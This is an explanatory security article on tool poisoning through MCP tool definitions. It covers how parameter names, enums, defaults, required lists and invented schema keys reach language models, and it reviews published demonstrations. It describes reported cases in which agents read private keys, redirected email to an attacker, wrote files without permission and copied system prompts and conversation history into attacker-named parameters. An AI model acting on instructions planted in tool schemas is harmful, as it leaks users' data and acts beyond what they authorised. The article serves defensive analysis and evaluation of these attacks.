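# Instructions hidden in tool parameter schemas: names, types, enums, defaults and required fields

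## What a tool definition contains and how a model reads it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by querying a database, sending an email or editing a file. It takes each action through a tool, a function that the model can call and other software runs. Whoever supplies the tool writes a short tool definition, which the model reads to find out what the tool does and what inputs it takes. Part of the definition is free text, and the rest is a schema, a structured list of the tool's parameters (its inputs) with their names, types and permitted values.

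Because the model reads the tool definition, an attacker can hide instructions in it. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a model will read it, and the model acts on that text as if its user or developer had written it. Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool definition. The first widely noticed report, in April 2025, concerned the tool's free-text description. But the same supplier also writes each parameter's name, allowed values and default, and this text can contain instructions too.

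### How an agent uses a tool

Much of the public work on the problem concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that supplies tools and runs them. The client is the application the user works in, such as the code editor Cursor. It passes the tool definitions to the model and sends the model's calls to the server.

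In the July 2026 version of the specification, covered by Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. The client puts these into the model's context (all the text the model has available when it writes) along with the user's request. If the user asks for 2 plus 4 and one of the definitions describes an adding tool, the model writes a call containing the tool's name and a value for each input. The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs the function, and the client passes the result back to the model, which uses it to answer. *MCP Tools*, written by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic, describes the same loop but adds that some clients ask the user to approve the call first, which the specification recommends but does not require.

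The model never contacts the server itself, so it relies entirely on the tool's definition. The definition normally arrives before anyone has decided to use the tool, alongside the definitions from every other server the client has connected. However, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, recent OpenAI models can search for tools and load a definition only when they need it. A definition that the client never loads cannot influence the model. OpenAI also suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions visible to the model.

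The list of tools can also change, in which case the server may notify the client, which then fetches the new definitions. The specification allows the list to vary over time and with the caller's credentials. It forbids a server to vary the list from one connection to the next, but a malicious server could ignore that rule.

### A tool that adds two numbers

The harmless definition below is the running example from here on. It adds a third parameter to an example from the specification, a tool with the description "Add two numbers", so that every field of interest appears once.

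```json
{
  "name": "add",
  "description": "Add two numbers",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "a": { "type": "number", "description": "First number" },
      "b": { "type": "number", "description": "Second number" },
      "rounding": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "How to round the sum",
        "enum": ["none", "whole"],
        "default": "none"
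      }
    },
    "required": ["a", "b"]
  }
}
```

The tool's name is `add`, and its description is the sentence on the next line. Everything under `inputSchema` is the input schema, written in a notation called JSON Schema. The keys inside `properties` (`a`, `b` and `rounding`) are the parameter names. Each parameter has a type and its own description, which is separate from the description of the whole tool. The enum lists the only values that `rounding` may take, and the default is the suggested value if the caller leaves `rounding` out. The required list at the end names the parameters that every call must include.

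An MCP tool definition can also include a display title, icons, a schema for the tool's output, and annotations that describe the tool's behaviour. The specification warns clients to treat the annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends that tool names have at most 128 characters, drawn from unaccented letters, digits and three punctuation marks. It gives no such advice for parameter names, so these can be as long as a sentence.

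The input schema has also become more permissive. Since July 2026 it may use any keyword in the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026). MCP also adds a keyword that JSON Schema does not define, `x-mcp-header`, which a server can attach to a parameter so that network equipment can read its value. A client that rejected every definition containing a non-standard keyword would therefore reject some that comply with the MCP specification.

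### From a function's signature to a schema

Few programmers write such a schema by hand. With FastMCP, a Python framework for building servers, the source of the running example could be this short:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def add(a: float, b: float,
        rounding: Literal["none", "whole"] = "none") -> float:
    """Add two numbers"""
```

The first line passes the function to the framework. As Beretta and colleagues show with a similar function, FastMCP takes the tool's name from the function's name, the description from the docstring (the comment in triple quotation marks) and the input schema from the parameters. In *Poison everywhere*, a post for the security company CyberArk, Kosman (2025) traces the schema to Pydantic, a Python library that turns type declarations into JSON Schema. The declared types become schema types, the `Literal` becomes the enum, and the value after the equals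 sign becomes the default. A parameter with no default goes in the required list. Pydantic also adds titles that the programmer didn't write. In Kosman's printout of an addition tool, parameter `a` has the title "A" and the whole schema has the title "addArguments". The short version above lacks only parameter descriptions, which a programmer has to attach separately.

Other libraries do much the same. OpenAI's software kits convert Pydantic objects in Python, or Zod objects in JavaScript, into function schemas. In the Transformers library, which many people use to run open-weight models, a developer can pass a Python function directly as a tool.

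In ordinary programming, parameter names only help people read the code, and renaming `b` to `second_number` throughout a function doesn't change what the program does. But when a library generates a tool definition from the function, the name also becomes part of the prompt and may influence what the model does. Beretta and colleagues point out that naming a parameter as a summary of the user's environment may be enough to make a helpful model supply one, even if the description contains no instruction to do so.

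Developers have good reasons to put guidance for the model in tool definitions. OpenAI advises them to write clear, detailed function names and parameter descriptions and to use enums to make invalid calls impossible. It also advises them to imagine an intern who has only the definition to work from, and to add the answers to the intern's questions to the prompt. Legitimate definitions therefore contain a lot of guidance, some of it phrased as orders, and a check that flagged every imperative sentence would flag many well-made tools.

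The generator offers no protection, because the client receives JSON and cannot check whether a library derived it from working code. Kosman edited the part of the Python MCP library that builds the schema, so that the server sent fields with no counterpart in the function.

### Which fields reach the model

A field in the server's JSON can be lost in at least two places before it reaches the model. The client may drop it, and so may the software that converts the definition into the model's prompt format. For example, OpenAI's interface accepts a function's name, description, parameters and a strictness setting. It has no field for MCP's icons or annotations, so a client that uses it has to discard them or copy them into another field.

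For open-weight models anyone can inspect the second conversion. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a format named harmony, and the documentation that OpenAI (2025) distributes with the harmony software includes a sample tool list. The schema no longer looks like JSON there. It has turned into a type declaration in the style of the programming language TypeScript. In that style the adding tool reads:

```typescript
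// Add two numbers
type add = (_: {
// First number
a: number,
// Second number
b: number,
// How to round the sum
rounding?: "none" | "whole", // default: none
}) => any;
```

The descriptions have become comments. The enum is written as alternatives separated by a bar, and the default appears in a comment at the end of the line. The required list is replaced by a question mark after the one optional parameter.

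The sample does not cover unusual cases, such as a key that JSON Schema does not define. For those, one has to read the chat template, the program that assembles the prompt when a developer runs the model through Transformers. The gpt-oss template looks up a fixed set of keys by name and ignores the rest. A full copy of it accompanies a derived model on Hugging Face.

| Field | What the gpt-oss template puts in the prompt |
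|---|---|
| Tool name, tool description | The text as written |
| Parameter name | The text as written |
| Parameter description | The text as written, but nothing if the parameter sits inside a nested object |
| Type | A standard word such as `number`; `any` for a type it does not recognise; the entries as written if the type is a list |
| Enum | The values as written for text parameters; nothing for numbers |
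| Default | The value, whether or not it matches the type or the enum |
| Required list | A question mark after each parameter that is not in the list |
| Non-standard keyword | Nothing |

So an instruction in an invented key would never reach a gpt-oss model by this route. An instruction in the required list would not reach it either, because the template only compares the list with the parameter names and never prints it. Text in a parameter name, an enum value or a default would reach the model unchanged. The template does not limit the length of this text or check that parameter names look like ordinary names.

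This evidence covers only the template. Developers who run gpt-oss directly through the harmony library use different code, but the output should be similar. A maintainer of the template wrote in a discussion on OpenAI's model page that the template generally follows the library's output. Carrigan's *Chat template cleanups + latest fixes*, a change to OpenAI's own copy of the template, contains the same lines for tool names, descriptions, parameter names and question marks.

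Other developers have made similar choices. The code for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, in a copy on Hugging Face, also rewrites schemas in TypeScript style and carries over only the constraints on a set list. For an array, these are the minimum and maximum number of items. Another template on Hugging Face sorts the parameters alphabetically and picks out the description and the enum by name. As a side effect, it skips any parameter whose name matches one of five schema keywords, so the model would not see a parameter named `type`.

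The older approach is to print the whole definition in the prompt. Kosman writes that before MCP, developers usually put tool descriptions into the prompt as JSON, and the chat templates that came with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 still do this. Qwen's template wraps the JSON in XML-style tags, which the blog post *ChatML vs Harmony* treats as typical of the ChatML family of prompt formats. With this approach, the prompt contains the enum as a list and the default as a labelled value. It also contains the full required list, including any entry that matches no parameter, and any invented key with its contents.

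The common warning that a model reads every field of the schema is therefore true for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 but false for gpt-oss. The same poisoned definition can affect one model and not another, even if both resist manipulation equally well. Every format has to include parameter names, however, because the model needs them to write a call.

The gpt-oss template places the tool list in the developer message, directly below the developer's own instructions. According to *ChatML vs Harmony*, harmony's order of authority ranks the developer above the user and tool results last. A tool definition written by a third party therefore enters the prompt at a higher rank than the user's request, even though the tool's output has the lowest rank.

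### What is not public for closed models

OpenAI says in its guide that it injects functions into the system message "in a syntax the model has been trained on", but it does not publish that syntax. Outsiders therefore do not know whether titles, nested descriptions or non-standard keywords reach its commercial models, or whether OpenAI cleans the text first. The harmony format is only a reasonable guess, partly because it puts tools in the developer message rather than the system message.

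Experiments can reduce the uncertainty. When Kosman put an instruction into an invented key, the agent in Cursor acted on it, so at least one non-standard keyword reached the model by that route in May 2025. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the client or the provider might have removed the text, or the model might have read it and done nothing. Checking the token count is a cleaner test. OpenAI counts function definitions as input tokens (the word fragments by which it charges), so a developer could add a long unknown key to the adding tool and see whether the count rises.

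If a developer turns on OpenAI's strict mode, the schema also restricts what the model can write, a technique known as constrained decoding. A field can then shape the call even if its text never appears in the prompt.

### The April 2025 disclosure and the attacker assumed here

Invariant Labs, a small company that builds security software for agents, named tool poisoning in its *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025. Its example was an adding tool much like the one above, with a third parameter named `sidenote`. The tool's description began harmlessly, then told the model to read a configuration file and a private login key from the user's computer and pass their contents in `sidenote`. It also told the model not to mention this and to talk about the mathematics of addition while doing it.

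In Cursor, the agent did as the description asked. The user had to approve the call, but the approval window showed a short summary and hid the stolen key, even when expanded. Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the two researchers, wrote in his own account that Cursor did not show tool descriptions to the user, though the model received them in full.

Another experiment connected Cursor to two servers. One was trustworthy and could send email. The other offered only the adding tool, whose description now claimed that all email had to go to the attacker's address. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker, even though the adding tool never ran. According to Beurer-Kellner, this happens because most clients join all tool descriptions into a single prompt, and the model treats the whole prompt as background instructions.

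Invariant Labs named Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier as susceptible, but both experiments ran in Cursor, and the notice doesn't give the model or the number of attempts. The experiments show that the attack can work, but not how often.

In both cases the instruction was in the tool description, which is why much of the early attention went to that field. But the first attack also needed a spare text parameter in the schema, because `a` and `b` accept only numbers and the model would otherwise have had nowhere to put the stolen key. It is still unsettled whether the schema can also carry the instruction.

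The attacker assumed here controls only one tool definition. They may have published a useful-looking server, or they may have changed the definition after the user approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. They cannot alter the user's request, the client, the model or anybody else's tools. The tool's code works as it should and returns accurate results, which excludes attacks that hide instructions in a tool's output. Calls to the tool still go to the server that supplied it, so the attacker receives whatever the model writes into the arguments. To do anything more, the attacker must use permissions the agent already has. For example, an agent that cannot open files cannot leak a login key that exists only in a file.

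## How each schema field can steer a tool call

A tool supplier can use a schema to influence a call in five ways. The model may read text in the schema as an instruction. A parameter name can prompt the model to supply a particular piece of data, because filling in the parameters is part of the task. A default gives the model a ready-made value, an enum limits the values it may choose from, and a required list specifies which parameters it must fill in.

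Some schema fields depend more than others on the model's compliance. An instruction in a parameter description has no effect if the model doesn't follow it. An enum can take effect even when the model would otherwise very likely give a different answer, provided that software enforces the schema as the model generates the call. The published standards define which calls a schema permits, but only experiments can measure whether a model complies when it has a choice.

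### What JSON Schema enforces

JSON Schema exists mainly for validation. A validator compares JSON with a schema and accepts or rejects it. In a tool call, the JSON contains the arguments, the values the model has written for the parameters. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) specifies that a schema follows the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema unless it names another.

The core document of that edition, *JSON Schema* by Wright, Andrews and colleagues (2022), separates assertions from annotations. An assertion can make a validator reject the arguments, while an annotation only attaches information that other software may use or ignore. In the table below, the rules for `additionalProperties` and unknown keywords come from the core document. The others come from its companion, *JSON Schema Validation* by Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2020).

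| Keyword | Can it make a validator reject a call? | Rule in the 2020-12 edition |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Yes | One of seven words (`null`, `boolean`, `object`, `array`, `number`, `string`, `integer`), or a list of them |
| `enum` | Yes | A list of values of any type; the argument must equal one of them |
| `const` | Yes | A single value of any type; equivalent to an enum with one entry |
| `required` | Yes | A list of different strings; the call must include an argument with each of those names |
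| `additionalProperties` | Yes | A schema for arguments that the tool definition does not declare; if the supplier leaves it out, any such argument passes |
| `default` | No | Any value; it should fit the parameter's own schema but does not have to |
| `title`, `description` | No | Any string |
| Unknown keyword | No | Validators should treat it as an annotation |

Of these fields, only `type` has a fixed vocabulary. Putting a sentence there would make the schema invalid, because every schema must conform to a meta-schema (a schema that describes schemas). MCP requires clients and servers to validate schemas, so a compliant client would detect the error. If a client skipped this check, the text might still reach a model. For example, the gpt-oss template prints the entries of a list of types as written.

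A client that validated every schema would catch an instruction in `type` but miss the same instruction almost anywhere else. Enum values, defaults, descriptions, entries in the required list and parameter names can all contain a whole sentence without making the schema invalid, and the standard sets no maximum length for any of them.

### Text that may read as an instruction

Parameter descriptions are the obvious place for text, since they exist to explain something to a reader. In the companion document, Wright and colleagues assumed that reader would be a person, and wrote that `title` and `description` could "decorate a user interface". Language models also read tool definitions, and *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) calls schema descriptions a second instruction channel. A validator doesn't check what a description means, so it accepts a page of instructions as well as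 "First number".

Titles are easier to overlook, because libraries often add them automatically and they usually repeat the parameter name, but models can read them too. In *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, Hungerford (2026) gave Google's Gemini models a schema in which some options had both a constant and a display title. When asked for the allowed values, the models quoted the titles and never the constants. So by that route the titles reached the models and the constants did not, although a validator enforces the constants. A reviewer who checked only the constants would miss the text the models had read.

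Invented keys are legal as well. According to Wright and colleagues, a schema may contain keys that are not keywords, and software should treat a keyword it doesn't know as an annotation. In the adding tool, a supplier could write this for the second number:

```json
"b": {
  "type": "number",
  "description": "Second number",
  "x-note": "Usually the smaller of the two"
}
```

A validator would accept and reject the same calls as before. The rule may well last, because it also appears in *JSON Schema* by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), a draft successor standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force that is not yet ready for adoption.

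The standard's `$comment` keyword lets a schema's author leave notes for the people who maintain it. Software must not show these comments to end users and may delete them at any time. Wright and colleagues also forbid software to act on their contents, a rule that predates the widespread use of schemas in prompts. If a client pastes the raw schema into a prompt, the model receives the comment, but the standard requires that it stay hidden from the user.

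MCP's looser rules of July 2026 allowed such text in more places. *Tools `inputSchema` & `outputSchema` Conform to JSON Schema 2020-12* (McBride and Hungerford, 2026) explains that the top level of an input schema could previously contain only `type`, `properties` and `required`. However, each parameter's own schema could be any object, so descriptions, enums and invented keys were already possible one level down. McBride and Hungerford discuss two security risks of the change: a schema could make software fetch an address chosen by an attacker, or be so complicated that validating it would tie up the computer. They do not discuss text aimed at the model.

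A key that a validator ignores can still have an effect without involving the model. For example, `x-mcp-header` exposes a parameter's value to network equipment, so the Model Context Protocol warns developers not to mark passwords or personal data with it. An attacker who runs the server gains little from this exposure, but more parties can see the user's data.

### Parameter names that prompt for data

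When a model calls a tool, it uses the parameter names to work out what to write for each argument. Suppose the adding tool had a third parameter named `user_city`. If the user has mentioned living in Lyon, a model that tries to fill in every parameter may write "Lyon", even though the city has nothing to do with the sum.

Ordinary tools rely on this behaviour. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a shop in which one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, and a second tool adds items and has a parameter named `basket_id`. The model has to copy the identifier from the first result into the second call. No one tells it to do so at the time; the parameter name is enough to show which part of the conversation to copy. A client that banned names referring to earlier context would break tools of this kind.

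Nothing in JSON Schema connects a parameter to the tool's purpose, so a validator can't detect that an addition tool doesn't need a city. It also accepts a call that leaves out a parameter that isn't on the required list, so an optional `user_city` collects data only when the model fills it in.

A parameter's type determines how much data it can collect. A true-or-false parameter can carry at most one bit per call. An enum with *n* values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three values. A string without a maximum length can hold an entire document.

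A name is also less effective than an instruction at getting information the model hasn't yet read. It works most directly on information already in the model's context, such as the user's earlier messages or the results of other tools. To supply something from an unopened file, the model would first have to decide to open it. A name might prompt that, but an instruction can spell out the steps.

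### Defaults

In the standard, Wright and colleagues recommend but don't require that a default satisfy the parameter's own schema. In the adding tool, the default for `rounding` could be `nearest`, although the enum allows only `none` and `whole`. The schema would still be valid, but if a model copied the default into a call, the call would be invalid. The default for the number `a` could likewise be a sentence, where a reviewer expects a number. The same goes for `examples`, a keyword for sample values.

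Validators do not use a schema's defaults to fill in missing values, according to *Annotations*, a page in the JSON Schema reference guide. If the model leaves out `rounding` and the client doesn't insert a value, the call reaches the server without one, and what happens next depends on the tool's code. The code's default normally matches the schema's, unless someone has edited the schema by hand.

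A default in the schema changes a call only if the model copies it or the client inserts it. An attacker who runs the server gains little when the model copies a plain value such as `none`, because the tool's code could have used that value anyway. A default that describes a value is more useful to the attacker. For example, if the default is "the user's current city", a model that tried to be helpful would look for the city and write its name, while one that took the default literally would copy the phrase, which gives the attacker no information.

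Defaults can also create a record of consent. Suppose a parameter named `share_usage_data` defaults to `true`, and the model copies that value. The server could have shared the data without asking, but the log now contains a call in which the user's agent appears to agree to it. An investigator would have to compare the call with the schema to see where the value came from.

### Required lists and undeclared arguments

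Adding `user_city` to the required list makes a call without it invalid. But the argument only has to be present, so an empty string would pass, and so would "unknown" or the name of a city where the user has never lived. A supplier can rule out some of these values with other keywords, such as `minLength` to reject an empty string or an enum that omits "unknown".

No keyword can ensure that the answer is true, because a validation keyword may accept or reject a value based only on the schema and the input, as Dusseault and colleagues state in their draft. A schema can therefore force the model to provide an answer, but the model can still make up a city if it doesn't have the correct one or won't reveal it.

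The required list may also name a parameter that the schema doesn't declare. Under the 2020-12 edition, a validator checks that each listed name appears among the call's arguments, but not that it appears under `properties`. The `additionalProperties` keyword determines whether a call may include the undeclared parameter.

Suppose the adding tool requires `a`, `b` and `user_city` but declares only `a`, `b` and `rounding`:

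| Arguments in the call | `additionalProperties` left out | `additionalProperties` set to `false` |
|---|---|---|
| `a`, `b` | Rejected: `user_city` is missing | Rejected: `user_city` is missing |
| `a`, `b`, `user_city` | Accepted, whatever the city's value | Rejected: the schema does not declare `user_city` |

If the keyword is left out, the required list in effect creates a new parameter with no type, description or maximum length. A person who reads only the declared parameters would not find it. If the keyword is set to `false`, no call can satisfy the schema, so the tool is unusable wherever software enforces it.

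Undeclared arguments are a problem even if the required list is accurate. The running example leaves out `additionalProperties`, so a call with an extra argument named `note` would pass validation. An attacker could ask for `note` in a poisoned description without listing it as a parameter. The Model Context Protocol recommends setting `additionalProperties` to `false` for tools that take no parameters, because otherwise the schema accepts any object. It makes no such recommendation for tools with parameters.

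A schema can also require a parameter without listing it in `required`. The keyword `dependentRequired` makes one parameter compulsory if another is present. A supplier could use it to leave `rounding` optional but require `reason` whenever `rounding` is included. The keywords `if` and `then` can make a requirement depend on a parameter's value, so that `reason` is compulsory only when `rounding` is `whole`. A scanner that read only `required` would miss these requirements.

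Some keywords that MCP now permits may never reach a model. Hungerford found that Anthropic's interface rejected any schema with `oneOf` at the top level, a keyword for choosing exactly one of several alternatives. OpenAI's older interface for chat models did the same. Both rejected the request before the model saw the tool.

### How constrained decoding enforces an enum

An enum appears to the model as a list of values in its prompt. The model will usually have good reason to choose from the list, but it can write something else unless constrained decoding prevents it.

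A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. For each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model picks one, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the procedure as follows:

1. Before the model writes the call, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next. This is possible because a schema already defines a set of acceptable JSON documents. Dusseault and colleagues say that it "notates a grammar".
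2. As the model writes, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar. Once the model has opened the value of `rounding`, the only permitted continuations are `none` and `whole`.
3. The model calculates its probabilities as usual, including those for words that the grammar does not permit.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
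5. The software picks a token from those that remain, and the process repeats from step 2 until the call is complete.

If the model gives a permitted token *x* the probability *p(x)*, and all permitted tokens together have the probability *P*, then the new probability of *x* is *p(x) / P*. All other tokens get probability zero, however likely they were before. Dividing by *P* keeps the ratios between permitted tokens the same, so if `whole` was twice as likely as `none` before, it still is.

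This is a different kind of influence from an instruction. A developer can tell the model to distrust tool definitions, and training may have taught it to do so. Either could change the probabilities in step 3, but not restore an answer that the software deletes in step 4. A `const` permits only one value, so the model has no choice.

If the software also enforces the required list, the model cannot write the closing bracket of the call until it has supplied every required parameter. Descriptions, titles, defaults and invented keys place no limits on the arguments, so they are not part of the grammar and can influence the call only if the model reads them.

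When the supplier is honest, the same mechanism protects the user. An adding tool that declares two numbers and sets `additionalProperties` to `false` has no field that can hold a stolen text file, even if another tool's poisoned description tells the model to include one. But whoever writes the definition also determines the grammar, so an attacker can use it to exclude the answers that a careful model would have given.

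Constrained decoding controls only the text inside a tool call. Unless the developer has set the model to call a tool every time, the model can still answer the user directly or reply with a question instead of making a call.

Schema enforcement is not always switched on. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, notes that only some systems enforce schemas, and only for the constraints they support. Hungerford tested one hosting company, DeepInfra, by telling models to break the schema on purpose. The models could write invalid calls, so DeepInfra was not enforcing the schema in that test.

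### An enum with no good answer

Suppose the supplier of the adding tool adds a parameter for storing the user's inputs:

```json
"storage": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "How long to store the inputs",
  "enum": ["month", "year", "forever"]
}
```

The supplier also makes `storage` a required field. The definition contains no explicit instructions, and every field complies with the standard. But the user has told the agent not to let any service store their data, and the enum has no value for refusing storage. All three permitted values favor a supplier that wants permission to keep the numbers.

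The user asks for 2 plus 4. Imagine that the model, if it could write anything, would write `none` 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each value counts as one token. Under constrained decoding, the software deletes `none` and divides the other probabilities by 0.10, their total:

| Value | Probability if the model could write anything | Probability under constrained decoding |
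|---|---|---|
| `none` | 0.90 | 0 |
| `month` | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| `year` | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| `forever` | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the model makes the call, it is now certain to agree to storage. That would be true even if it had given `none` a probability of 99.9%. The user's wishes still have some effect, since the model is most likely to choose the shortest period. To respect them fully, the model would have to avoid the tool, perhaps by doing the sum itself.

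The user might still catch the problem, because Model Context Protocol advises clients to show the user a call's arguments before sending it. The user would then see that `storage` was set to `month` and could stop the call. But unless the client also displayed the schema, the user couldn't tell that the model had been unable to refuse, and it would look as though the agent had ignored the instruction.

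Without constrained decoding, the model would write `none` in nine cases out of ten. If no one validates the call, the server receives a clear refusal, so the supplier could still store the numbers but could not claim that the agent had agreed. The call could easily go unvalidated. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, but Hungerford found that neither the Python nor the TypeScript development kit for MCP does so faithfully for 2020-12 schemas by default.

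If the server does validate the call, it rejects `none` and returns an error. Under MCP, clients should pass such errors to the model so it can correct its arguments and retry. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same cycle of validation, error and repair as a way to use schemas without relying on constrained decoding. With a legitimate tool, this lets the model fix a mistake such as a misspelt date, but here the model can satisfy the schema only by agreeing to storage.

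Repetition alone would make agreement more likely. If the model had an independent 10% chance of writing a permitted value on each attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 27% in three attempts (1 − 0.9³) and about 65% in ten. Real attempts are not independent, though, because after the first failure the model's context contains the rejected call and probably a message listing the permitted values. The schema doesn't determine whether that makes the model more likely to pick one or prompts it to give up and tell the user why.

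The same design can collect information as well as consent. If a parameter named `user_role` with the values `student`, `employee` and `manager` replaces `storage`, each answer describes the user. One call reveals at most 1.6 bits, far less than a free-text parameter could, but the list looks like an ordinary menu on a registration form. The answers may be unreliable. If the model has no information about the user's role and the enum has no `unknown` value, constrained decoding will make it guess, and the server cannot distinguish the guess from a fact.

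## Demonstrations in working clients

In May 2025, researchers at two security companies tested whether models act on text hidden in a schema in applications already in use for work. Kosman, at CyberArk, put instructions into four parts of a tool definition and loaded the tool in the code editor Cursor. Pearcy (2025), in the HiddenLayer post *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, added parameters named after the private information they were meant to collect and ran the tool in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for its Claude models. Several of the attempts worked, but neither researcher reports a success rate.

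### Four tests in Cursor

Kosman coined the term "full-schema poisoning" for tool poisoning through any field of a tool's definition. He argued that earlier work had looked mostly at descriptions, although the model also processes the names, types, defaults and required list. To test this, he started from Invariant Labs' adding tool, which has a spare text parameter named `sidenote`. In three of the tests, he used his edited copy of the MCP library to send an instruction in a field he chose, and he captured the network traffic to confirm that the server had sent it.

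Kosman first put an instruction in the type field of `sidenote`, where a schema would normally have only the word `string`. Cursor rejected the schema as invalid and did not run the tool. He recorded the test as a failure and attributed it to strict type checking in the client. The model may never have had a chance to act on the instruction, so the test doesn't show whether it would have followed one in that position. Kosman warned that other clients might be less strict, because MCP did not require such checks at the time.

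Kosman next put the instruction in the required list. The schema was still valid, and the text reached the model. The model then tried to make a call, but Cursor rejected it because it contained an argument that the schema didn't declare. Kosman counts this as a partial success because, in his view, the instruction had already manipulated the model and only a check specific to Cursor stopped the call. That check was stricter than JSON Schema, which allows undeclared arguments by default.

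If the model copied the entry as an argument name, it may have been following the schema without treating the text as an order, since a required list specifies which arguments to include. An action outside the call, such as opening a private file, would be better evidence that the model obeyed the text. In that case, Cursor's refusal would have come too late to keep the file out of the model's context, and a later call could still have leaked it. Kosman adds that the attack might succeed more easily if the poisoned definition belonged to a different tool from the one the model was calling.

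In the third test, he put the instruction in the `sidenote` schema as the value of a key that JSON Schema doesn't define. Such keys are legal, so no check blocked them. Cursor accepted the definition, the model followed the instruction and the tool ran. The attack depended on Cursor passing the key to the model, which the gpt-oss template would not have done.

The last test needed no changes to the library. Kosman wrote an ordinary Python function with the description "Adds two numbers" and gave it a third parameter, whose name described the content obtained by reading the user's private login key. According to Kosman, the model inferred from the name what to do, and the attack succeeded.

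This is probably his most important result. Any supplier can choose a parameter name, and a reviewer who read only the description would see nothing wrong. The name also led the model to supply information that was not yet in the conversation, which is harder than getting it to copy what the user has already typed.

Kosman writes that the attack relied solely on the parameter name. He typed the words only there, but the library would normally have repeated them in the list of required parameters and in an automatic title, so the model may have seen them three times. The test can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of making the parameter compulsory.

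### What Kosman left untested

Kosman doesn't name the model, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to repeat the work, because Cursor lets users choose among models from several companies. He also doesn't say how many attempts he made. He says the description was clean in the parameter-name test but doesn't say so for the other three. Given his purpose, he probably cleaned it for those too. If he didn't, the original poisoned description could explain why the model obeyed in the invented-key test.

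He lists defaults among the fields the model processes and recommends that scanners check both defaults and enums. But he reports no tests of either, or of titles, tool names or parameter descriptions. His summary, "No field is safe", therefore goes further than his results, which are two successes, one partial success and one failure.

Kosman's diagnosis is better supported. He blames an assumption in MCP that a schema with correct syntax is also safe in meaning. In his tests, Cursor rejected outright only the definition with incorrect syntax. The other three were well formed, and on Kosman's reading the text in each influenced the model.

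### Parameter names in Claude Desktop

Pearcy had published his results two weeks earlier, on 15 May. He also used a tool that adds two numbers, with the description "Add two numbers", and gave it extra parameters that the addition never used. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He varied the names and looked at what the model wrote:

| What the parameter name asked for | What the model supplied |
|---|---|
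| The available tools | The names of tools on all connected servers |
| The tool's earlier calls | The adding tool's own calls in that session |
| The inputs and outputs of every earlier call | Those of all tools used in the session, including other servers' tools |
| The name of the model | The dated identifier of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| The conversation | Everything up to that point |
| The model's reasoning | Text very similar to the reasoning shown in Claude Desktop |
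| The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | A long text very similar to versions already public |

Kosman's parameter name led the model to read a file. Nearly everything in Pearcy's table was already in the model's context, so the model only had to copy it into the call. The records of earlier calls are probably the most damaging item in the table, because they can include whatever the user has fetched through other tools, such as emails or database records. A server that supplies only a tool for adding numbers would otherwise never receive this data.

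A model can also make up an answer to fill a parameter, and Pearcy checked for this in two cases. He compared the reasoning in the call with the reasoning that Claude Desktop displayed, and concluded that they were similar enough to show the model had not invented it. He also compared the system prompt with published ones, and found a close match apart from some unpublished changes, such as details about the model's knowledge cut-off and the 2024 US presidential election. These differences could be real updates or copying errors, but a model is unlikely to have produced such a close match by chance.

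None of these definitions contained an order, which may help to explain why the attack worked on a model with some resistance to malicious instructions. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) write in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can often notice when an injection tells it to do something malicious. A parameter meant to hold the conversation looks more like an extra field on a form than a malicious instruction.

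Pearcy then used the list of tools for a second attack. He changed the adding tool's description so that the agent would write a file with another server's tool if the user refused the addition. When he refused, the file appeared, and Claude Desktop had not asked for permission to write it. This was ordinary tool poisoning because the instruction was in the description, but the attacker had learned from the parameter which other tools were available to misuse.

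In another version, the function sent the model's name, its reasoning and the conversation to an outside web address. An attacker needs this step to get the data only if the server runs on the user's own computer.

Pearcy writes that the client's response to the attack varied, so an attacker has to persevere and check the results. He says the hardest part was finding out which parameter names drew out which data. He lists the names that worked, but not how many he tried or how many runs each one took. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested a parameter of the same kind, which asks for the model's name, and found an average success rate of 76.5% across ten models.

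### How a failed test became a common example

By March 2026, Kosman's results were being reported differently. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 types of threat to MCP systems, with full-schema poisoning as MCP-11. The entry repeats, almost word for word, Kosman's claim that every part of the schema is a potential injection point, and it correctly credits CyberArk with making the invented key work. It then gives five "common examples": instructions in the type, the required list, a new key, a default and a title.

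Kosman had tested only three of the items on this list. The type failed, the required list partly succeeded and the new key worked. He reported no test of defaults or titles. The list also leaves out parameter names, which were his other full success. Kosman wrote that some clients may run a call with a poisoned required list, while Shen and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attack succeeds in clients with loose validation.

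Their method makes the list look better supported than it is. They kept a threat only if there was documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or in real use. But they applied this rule to each of the 38 categories, not to each example within a category, so one success with an invented key was enough to admit the whole entry. A reader who knew the rule but had not read Kosman's post could easily conclude that someone had made type poisoning work.

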